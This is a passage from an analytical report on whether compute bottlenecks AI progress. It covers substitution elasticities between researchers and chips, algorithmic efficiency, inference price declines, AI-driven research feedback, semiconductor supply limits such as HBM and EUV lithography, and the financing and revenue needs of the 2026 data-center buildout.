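|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

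They call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how well the compute model's results hold up. An elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes, although with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could still be 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

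The experiments model has a worse problem, because research compute is always one-third of training compute in the data. The number of tests a company can run therefore never changes, and the regression can't show how companies respond to changes in it. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the model's close fit (its R² is 0.98). Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has moved. The level of the ratio matters less, so Epoch AI's much lower estimate of the share that OpenAI spends on final training runs would not be a problem if the share had always been that small.

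Trends also cause problems for both models. Over these ten years, compute got cheaper and developers discovered that bigger AI models work better. That discovery alone would have led them to buy far more compute per researcher, but the compute model attributes the whole increase to the lower price.

Which economic model fits better depends on how much small tests reveal about a large AI model. Developers run some tests near full scale, so small tests can't be enough, but they do save compute by eliminating bad ideas early. A short-run elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess, though the evidence for it is thin.

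### Five decades with a small weight on compute

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, find that the Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labor fits about five decades of AI research reasonably well. With those weights, ten times the labor multiplies output by 6.3 and ten times the compute by only 1.6, which seems to contradict the idea that compute is the bottleneck.

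Their central observation is that the number of AI papers and patents has doubled about every ten years, while computing resources have doubled about every two. Compute therefore grows 32-fold in ten years, and 32^0.2 is 2, which matches the doubling of papers and patents. They also compare the function with scores on machine-learning tests, chess ratings, and an index they built from 8,858 task-dataset combinations.

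They took the 0.2 from capital's share of income in American research and development organizations, rather than fitting it to any of this. In a Cobb–Douglas model, each input's weight equals its share of the income that production generates. Pay accounts for about 80 percent of value added in those organizations, which leaves 20 percent for capital. This is the earlier cost-share test applied to an entire sector. The earlier results for Anthropic correspond to a weight on compute of 0.58 to 0.79.

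The first reason Douglas and Verstyuk disagree with Whitfill and Wu is that the two papers estimate different numbers. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate the weight on compute, γ, and assume that the elasticity, σ, is 1. A small weight is compatible with any elasticity, so their fit is not evidence that people can replace chips. Assuming that σ is 1 also implies that compute's share of spending stays constant when its price falls. At the leading AI developers that share is now far above 20 percent, so either σ is above 1, as in the compute model, or modern AI research depends on compute in a way that most research doesn't.

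The period and the measures of output also matter. For most of those decades AI researchers worked on ordinary computers. Douglas and Verstyuk measure all American investment in computing and assume that AI research always used the same share of it. They note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, so AI's share has probably grown quickly.

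People also write papers and patents, so we should expect their number to rise with the number of people. Test scores are closer to what developers care about, and the index of test results doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. A weight of 0.2 on compute can still explain that if the compute devoted to AI doubled every six months, as it did for notable models between 2010 and 2022, because output would then double every 2.5 years. This supports the small weight, but less strongly than it seems to, because the index also rises whenever researchers invent new tests.

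Nobody has yet published a direct test, in which a laboratory gives some teams more researchers and others more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the evidence on substitution inconclusive and proposes that developers assign researchers and compute to teams at random. As a cheaper alternative, it suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

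### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Better algorithms might replace compute even if researchers can't do so directly. *Algorithmic efficiency* rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach the same level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from hundreds of past models that algorithmic efficiency had improved nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

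If those gains were available to everyone, a lab with a fixed number of chips could have shared in nearly all of that progress. Ho and colleagues assumed roughly this. They considered whether new algorithms had changed the scaling law's exponents, which would make the gains larger for larger models, and concluded from their statistical fits that the effect was negligible.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by training models themselves. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. All of them combined, including the move to the Transformer from the older LSTM network, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate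 gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the gain they could explain to only about 76-fold, hundreds of times less than 22,000-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives this breakdown:

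| Change in algorithms | Saving at 2023 compute | Does the saving grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Hoffmann's team corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text in 2022.

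These results suggest that a developer with little compute would have gained far less from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have brought. Algorithms and compute look like complements here. Developers with fewer chips may also miss discoveries, since an idea that helps only at scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

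The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on two curves keeping their slopes far beyond that size. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning took a large share of training compute. But the qualitative result doesn't depend on the exact multiple. It also comes from controlled experiments, whereas Ho and colleagues had to infer progress from models that differed in many ways at once.

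Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this would mean if the supply of chips stopped growing. In it, a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more compute.

They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have large training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount, as university laboratories do now. Past progress would then understate how well algorithms could replace compute, though we can't tell from it by how much.

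### Cheaper answers and the demand for chips

Inference has become cheaper much faster than chips have. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is six times as fast as the price of computing fell.

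Their best-known example is GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent with an OpenAI o3 model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, far above the trend.

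Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate the causes, they look at models with published parameters. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. For these models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. After they adjust for cheaper hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remains, which they attribute to better algorithms.

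Some of that threefold gain came from using more compute elsewhere. Developers often train a large, expensive model and then use its output to train a small, cheap one, a technique called distillation. The small model's low running cost depends on compute the developer already used to train the large one. Falling prices therefore overstate how far algorithms alone can replace chips.

Whether cheaper answers reduce the need for chips depends on how many more answers customers ask for. If the price of an answer halves and customers ask for 50 percent more answers, total spending falls by a quarter. If they ask for three times as many, it rises by half. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal.

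AI so far looks like coal, with total use rising as efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over the same period, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell more than a thousandfold on Roodman's trend. A company serving the same customers with the same quality of answers would have needed almost no compute by the end, so demand grew faster than efficiency. However, the figures can't show how much of that growth came from lower prices, because the models also got much better and would have attracted customers even at the old prices.

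Developers also spend the savings on harder problems. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running whichever model holds the record on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and produce much longer chains of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress disappears when the cost of running the model is held constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests, competition mathematics and software repair, where reinforcement learning may have improved models without making them more expensive to run.

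Efficiency gains may not ease the compute limit on research at all. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for any given result. A laboratory could run twice as many tests, but if it uses the saving to make its next model twice as ambitious, each useful test also doubles in size, and the number it can run stays the same. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their experiments model, in which algorithmic advances don't change how many tests a laboratory can run.

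### AI systems as research labor

A company takes months to hire and train a researcher, but it can run another copy of an AI model as soon as it has a chip free. Whitfill and Wu write research labor as

L = H + (A × K_inf) ÷ c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. A laboratory with 1,000 people and AI systems that do the work of 9,000 more has ten times its original labor, as in the worked example.

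Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who may find still better algorithms, so progress could accelerate without new chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops the acceleration. The exception is if each discovery makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

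Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The elasticity matters most when labor is that abundant. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from ten times the labor to a thousand times adds only about 10 percent to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ. They ask how strong the feedback is today, and multiply three numbers:

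1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both grow threefold a year, which makes this 1.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.
3. The gain in index points when algorithmic efficiency improves, about 6.5 points for each unit on a logarithmic scale.

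Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is above 1, which requires each one-point improvement to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that its models made them four times as productive, and those models score 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent a point, below the 15 percent required. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

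Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the threshold corresponds to AI alone raising research productivity about sevenfold a year. If each point raised productivity 9 percent, the yearly increase would be a little over threefold.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year when the estimate covers all stages of training. If research effort still grows threefold, the required gain is 42 percent a point at the 1.5-fold rate and only 7 percent at the 10-fold rate. The 9 percent estimate would meet only the second requirement. The 1.5-fold rate is more relevant if compute stops growing, because it excludes the gains that appear only at scale.

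Evidence on what AI agents can achieve on their own is mixed. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Speedups from human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1 percent. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Newer models may get further before they stop finding improvements.

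Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a simple count of AI researchers misses the difference between capability and efficiency. In most models, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli defines *capability* as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* as how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

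Progress accelerates with fixed compute and staff only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both AI's effective labor and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for effective labor and 3.45 for the ceiling, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli takes the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, from an economic model because nobody has measured it. The elasticity affects only the ceiling estimate, which would still be about 1.35 if it were 0.

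The efficiency figure is much more fragile. Tadepalli gets it by dividing efficiency's growth rate of 0.92 a year by research labor's 0.86, which leaves out experimental compute. The paper's appendix gives a rate of about 1.15 for research inputs when they include experimental compute, and dividing by that gives 0.8, which is below the threshold. Whether AI progress could accelerate without more chips therefore depends partly on whether experimental compute counts as a research input. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on the same question.

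AI systems that do research also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip running an AI researcher isn't available for experiments. If AI systems did all the research, doubling a laboratory's chips would double both its experiments and its labor, so research effort would double whatever the value of σ. One percent more compute would then add 1 percent to research effort, and no other input in the formula could add anything.

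## What limits the growth of chip supply

If AI systems take over most AI research, progress will depend mainly on how fast companies can add chips. Chip output can't grow faster than the slowest part of its supply chain, and some parts take much longer to expand than others. Most of the lead times in the table come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chip factories and data centers.

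| Part of the supply chain | Time needed to expand | Expansion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Less than a chip factory | TSMC is building packaging plants alongside its factories |
| Memory factories | About 2 years | Significant new space from late 2027 or 2028 |
| Logic factories | 2 to 3 years | TSMC has nearly 25 building projects |
| Data centers and their power | 8 months to 5 years | About 20 gigawatts added in the US in 2026 |
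| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Output can grow about 30% a year | About 65 machines in 2026, perhaps 110 in 2028 |

Analysts often measure AI capacity in gigawatts, the electric power that data centers draw. One gigawatt, used continuously, would supply about 850,000 American homes.

### Packaging

Packaging, the step that joins logic chips to stacks of HBM, was one of the tightest limits on AI chips a few years ago. Patel thinks this limit is easier to relax than the others because assembling finished chips is much simpler than making them.

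Packages are getting bigger, though. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that TSMC now produces packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print at once (26 by 33 millimeters), and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. By area alone, a 300-millimeter wafer has room for 16 of the current packages but only 5 of the largest planned ones. Bigger packages hold more chips, so the packaging needed per unit of compute may not rise much, but large rectangles waste more of a round wafer. TSMC is also working on packaging with rectangular panels to hold down costs.

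### Memory factories

Memory makers can't respond quickly to the shortage because, according to Patel, low prices and losses in 2023 led them to build no new factories for three to four years. After prices rose, they took another three to six months to start building. A factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expects little new factory space before late 2027.

Until then, the limit is clean rooms, the sealed halls where chipmakers process wafers. Equipment makers are also expanding, but memory makers have nowhere to put many more machines. Micron, an American memory maker, bought an existing factory from a Taiwanese maker of older kinds of chip.

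One gigawatt of Rubin accelerators, Nvidia's newest, needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, roughly three times as many as it needs of the most advanced logic. The number is so high partly because the accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores only a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary DRAM. Building accelerators with ordinary DRAM instead could stretch the supply.

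Patel's objection is speed. The connections to memory leave a chip along its edges, and there is only so much edge. Along about 13 millimeters of it, one stack of the newest HBM can transfer 2,048 bits at a time, 10 billion times a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

Ordinary memory on the same stretch of chip edge transfers 64 to 128 billion bytes a second, 20 to 40 times slower than high-bandwidth memory. A logic chip using it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Slower accelerators might still suit AI agents that work unattended for hours, but Patel doubts that many customers would accept the delay, since the most valuable work is often urgent.

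### How AI takes memory from phones and computers

Because there are few new factories, AI companies get more memory mainly by outbidding other buyers. They sign longer contracts and pay more because they earn more from each chip than phone makers do. Patel estimates that the DRAM in an iPhone cost Apple about $50 before the shortage and about $150 by March 2026. Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to people who buy expensive phones, but a company that sells $150 phones can do neither, so it makes fewer phones.

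In March SemiAnalysis expected smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026, a 27 percent drop, and to between 500 and 600 million in 2027. The 2026 decline now looks smaller. In a forecast reported on December 3, 2026, IDC expected shipments of phones and of computers each to fall about 14 percent in 2026 and the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects cheap phones to lose the most, with the number priced under $200 falling from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

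This frees less memory than the fall in sales suggests. If phones and computers use 50 of every 100 DRAM wafers, a 14 percent fall in their sales frees at most 7 wafers, and probably fewer, because cheap phones contain less memory than expensive ones. Used for HBM, those 7 wafers would yield only as many bits as about 2 wafers of ordinary DRAM.

AI can't keep growing for long by taking a larger share of chip output. IDC says long-term supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity. Going from a tenth of the world's memory to half gives a buyer five times as much, but going from half to all of it would only double its supply. Patel sees the same limit in logic chips, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

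### Logic factories

A new logic factory takes two to three years to build, and Epoch AI estimates about two years for a major upgrade of an existing one. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, says it is expanding at an unprecedented pace. The company plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Its second factory in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an extra factory for 3-nanometer chips in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. (The 3-nanometer generation is the one that Rubin uses.)

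TSMC left its 2026 capital budget unchanged when it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% (Focus Taiwan, 2026), but that budget was already a record $60 billion to $64 billion. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, 张 reports, and UBS expects $90 billion. Most of that money won't produce chips until 2028 or later.

Meanwhile, TSMC has to decide who gets its output. Nvidia placed large orders early and agreed not to cancel them. According to Patel, Google realized late in 2025 how much it needed and asked for more TPUs, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Patel pieced this together from order data and admits it is partly a narrative, but it would explain why Google still buys so many Nvidia accelerators when it designs its own.

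Elon Musk wants to build a factory, Terafab, that could process a million wafers a month, far more than any single factory can today. Patel thinks Musk's companies could put up the clean room in a year or two but would struggle to learn how to make advanced chips. TSMC is now discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory.

### Data centers and their power

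Sources disagree most about how long it takes to build a data center. Patel, who points out that Amazon has built some in eight months, expects power to stop being a major limit within a couple of years. Epoch AI found that the largest sites take years to build. A 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to take about two years from the start of construction, and Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, four to five years. Both can be right, because companies can add capacity quickly by building many smaller sites. Only training runs that need a huge number of chips in one place have to wait for the largest sites.

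Power also costs little compared with chips, so companies have good reason to work around power shortages. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, splits the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus into about $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. If the power infrastructure cost three times as much, the campus would cost only about 10 percent more. A company without a grid connection can therefore afford to buy gas turbines and generate its own electricity, even at a much higher price.

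The evidence for this is mixed. According to Patel, Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, which suggests that turbines also have a long waiting list. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor, thinks access to power and suitable sites matters as much to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. The data center pipeline he describes would add 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032 and use about as much electricity as all American homes do now.

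### One company's lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. In each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin, which give off the light, and a series of extremely precise mirrors directs it onto the wafer. The machines cost $300 million to $400 million each.

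ASML can't double its output just by spending more. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors and other optical parts from the German company Zeiss, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute parts. After building a machine, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months putting it back together. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to produce them in large numbers.

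Patel uses these machines to estimate how many gigawatts of AI chips the world could make in a year by 2030:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of older 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of DRAM.
2. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it completes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours, or about 591,000 passes a year.
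4. Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which brings the total to about 700.
6. If all 700 machines made AI chips, they could make 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

The 200 gigawatts comes from every machine in use, since each one works for many years. The 100 machines ASML makes in 2030 would add capacity for only about 29 gigawatts a year.

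ASML's plans are slightly above Patel's figures. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to make 30 percent more in 2027, and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028. With both increases, it would make about 85 machines in 2027 and 104 to 110 in 2028, reaching Patel's 2030 figure two years early. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in October the company was considering an even larger increase for 2028.

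Even if ASML expanded much faster, the ceiling would rise only a little by 2030, because most of the machines in use by then either exist already or will be built in the next two years. The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 |
| ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028 and stays there | 215 |
| Machines delivered during 2030 don't count | 170 |
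| Half of all machines make chips for other products | 100 |
| The average machine processes 100 wafers an hour | 270 |
| DRAM needs half as many passes | 250 |

The ceiling depends most on AI's share of the machines. Patel acknowledges that phones and computers will keep some of them, and if AI gets 50 percent, the ceiling falls by half. Faster machines could raise it almost as much. Patel holds speed constant for simplicity, but ASML has more than doubled what its machines can do since the early models and also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Service and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's revenue.

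If the 5-nanometer wafers also need up to 20 passes each, DRAM accounts for about 0.8 million of Patel's total of 2 million passes. Memory makers hope to introduce 3D DRAM around the end of the decade. It stacks memory cells vertically and gets many more bits from each pass, but they would have to replace much of their factory equipment to make it.

Chipmakers could also make AI chips without EUV, on older 7-nanometer production lines. The interviewer estimated that moving from 7- to 4-nanometer production made Nvidia's chips less than three times as fast at a common kind of arithmetic. Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference, because large models run on many chips at once and older chips move data between them too slowly. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation. He also says Nvidia made both generations on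 the same process, so better design accounts for much of that gain. Chipmakers could copy part of that design improvement on older production lines, so those lines are a more useful fallback than he implies.

### When lithography would start to limit AI

Factory space limits chip supply more than EUV machines do today, because factories lack room to install many more machines. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, and a rough projection supports this. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If chips also do 40 percent more work per watt each year, the power they need grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add in 2026 would grow to 65 gigawatts added in 2028 and 117 in 2029. If half of the EUV machines make AI chips, they could supply enough for about 73 gigawatts in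 2028 and 86 in 2029, so demand would pass supply in 2029. Counting data centers outside the United States would bring that date forward.

Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports that ASML expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and Nordqvist adds that some customers want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. This evidence rests on customers' forecasts, which may overstate demand because a chipmaker that expects a shortage has a reason to ask for more machines than it needs.

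Money alone won't end the shortage of EUV machines soon. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center and its chips cost about $50 billion by Patel's estimate, so AI companies could pay several times the current price for the machines without much effect on their total costs. But ASML has never raised prices faster than it has improved its machines, and many of its suppliers don't believe that demand will grow as much as AI developers expect. A supplier that expands risks having idle factories if the demand doesn't arrive, as memory makers learned in 2023.

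### Can companies raise the money?

In 2026 the chip supply chain limits AI companies more than money does, but their spending is growing so fast that this could change. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the five companies' cash from operations for the first time. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, had already turned negative for Alphabet and Meta by October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

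If the five companies' spending doubled every year, as it roughly did in 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2029. That would be 18 percent of the American economy, which Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply is about $35 trillion. His projection is far lower, at about 3.6 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, but even that would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad or highway booms. Epoch AI notes that AI capital expenditure is close to $1 trillion a year and that speeding up the buildout would take dramatic economic changes.

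Companies that can't pay from their own cash have to borrow. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Epoch AI's August 2026 analysis, looked at how Anthropic did it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly all of that sum to debt that other companies raised on Anthropic's behalf:

- **Computing equipment.** Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created for this one deal. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the chips serve as collateral.
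- **Data centers.** Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. A company called Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies Anthropic.

In both cases, suppliers that profit from the deals agreed to cover part of the losses if a tenant stops paying. Broadcom, which arranges production of Google's TPUs, backs $30 billion of the equipment debt, and Google backs the data-center rent. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Part of that gap exists because the lenders without Broadcom's backing are repaid last.

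Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. That seems right for 2026, but its analysis covers one company in a period of extraordinary growth. Broadcom and two investment firms want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Supporting each gigawatt as it did the first could leave Broadcom owing as much as $580 billion if tenants stopped paying. Lenders will therefore have to take much more of the risk themselves, which Epoch AI expects them to do as the first deals build a record of payments.

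OpenAI's experience shows how quickly lenders can change their minds. Patel says that for about four months, companies refused to sign compute deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, fell sharply. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion, and companies stopped refusing.

Smaller cloud companies also have more trouble raising capital than the largest developers do. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, calls capital rather than compute the primary bottleneck in the buildout. All three companies borrow to buy chips that they rent out, and they lack the income that Amazon or Microsoft can draw on.

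Van Nieuwerburgh worries that these arrangements hide risk. A cloud company's own accounts may show little debt while the separate companies that own its data centers borrow heavily. If AI demand fell short of expectations, a few tenants could stop paying many lenders at the same time.

### The revenue needed to pay for a year's chips

Lenders will keep lending only if AI earns enough to repay them. The cost of a gigawatt gives a rough idea of how much that is. Five of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses make one gigawatt and cost $41 billion, with $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power. Suppose that the equipment lasts 5 years and the rest 20, and that investors want 8 percent a year, close to what lenders charged on the riskier parts of Anthropic's buildout. The yearly payment that covers a cost over *n* years at a return of *r* is

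payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

That comes to $7.0 billion a year for the equipment and $1.3 billion for the buildings and power. Electricity, staff and repairs add about $1 billion, for a total of $9.3 billion per gigawatt. This is just below Patel's figure of $10 billion a year to rent a gigawatt, so the assumptions look reasonable. Anthropic's accounts are another check. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending in the third quarter at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, enough for about 4 gigawatts. Patel expected Anthropic to have 5 or 6 by the end of the year.

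The 20 gigawatts that American companies add in 2026 would therefore cost about $187 billion a year. AI companies also have to pay for staff and other expenses. If they spend half of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic roughly does, they need about $370 billion of revenue a year to pay for the chips and data centers added in 2026 alone. Both figures depend heavily on how long the chips last.

| Working life of the equipment | Yearly cost per gigawatt | Yearly cost of 20 gigawatts | AI revenue needed a year |
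|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13.2 billion | $264 billion | $530 billion |
| 5 years | $9.3 billion | $187 billion | $370 billion |
| 7 years | $7.7 billion | $154 billion | $310 billion |

Some investors argue that a chip's useful life is three years or less, because each new generation makes the old one look slow and expensive. High rents for older chips in 2026 suggest a longer life, but those rents could fall quickly once new chips become easy to get.

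Actual revenue is much lower. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had passed $25 billion a year by February. Together they take in at least $93 billion a year, a quarter of the revenue the 2026 additions require. The gap is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI has probably grown since February and because many of the new chips will run Google's search engine, Meta's advertising or other companies' products. Those uses also earn money, but nobody reports how much of it comes from the new chips.

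Strong competition could also make chips much cheaper, even if manufacturing costs stayed the same, because most of the price of an Nvidia accelerator is Nvidia's margin. If computing equipment cost half as much, the revenue needed would fall by almost 40 percent.

The revenue required also grows each year that construction continues. If American companies added 20 gigawatts a year for five years, they would need about $1.9 trillion of AI revenue a year to pay for the resulting 100 gigawatts. That is more than the world spends on all software, though less than 5 percent of the $40 trillion that Anthropic says knowledge workers generate.

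### Slow adoption

Revenue may not arrive in time, because customers may change more slowly than AI models do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

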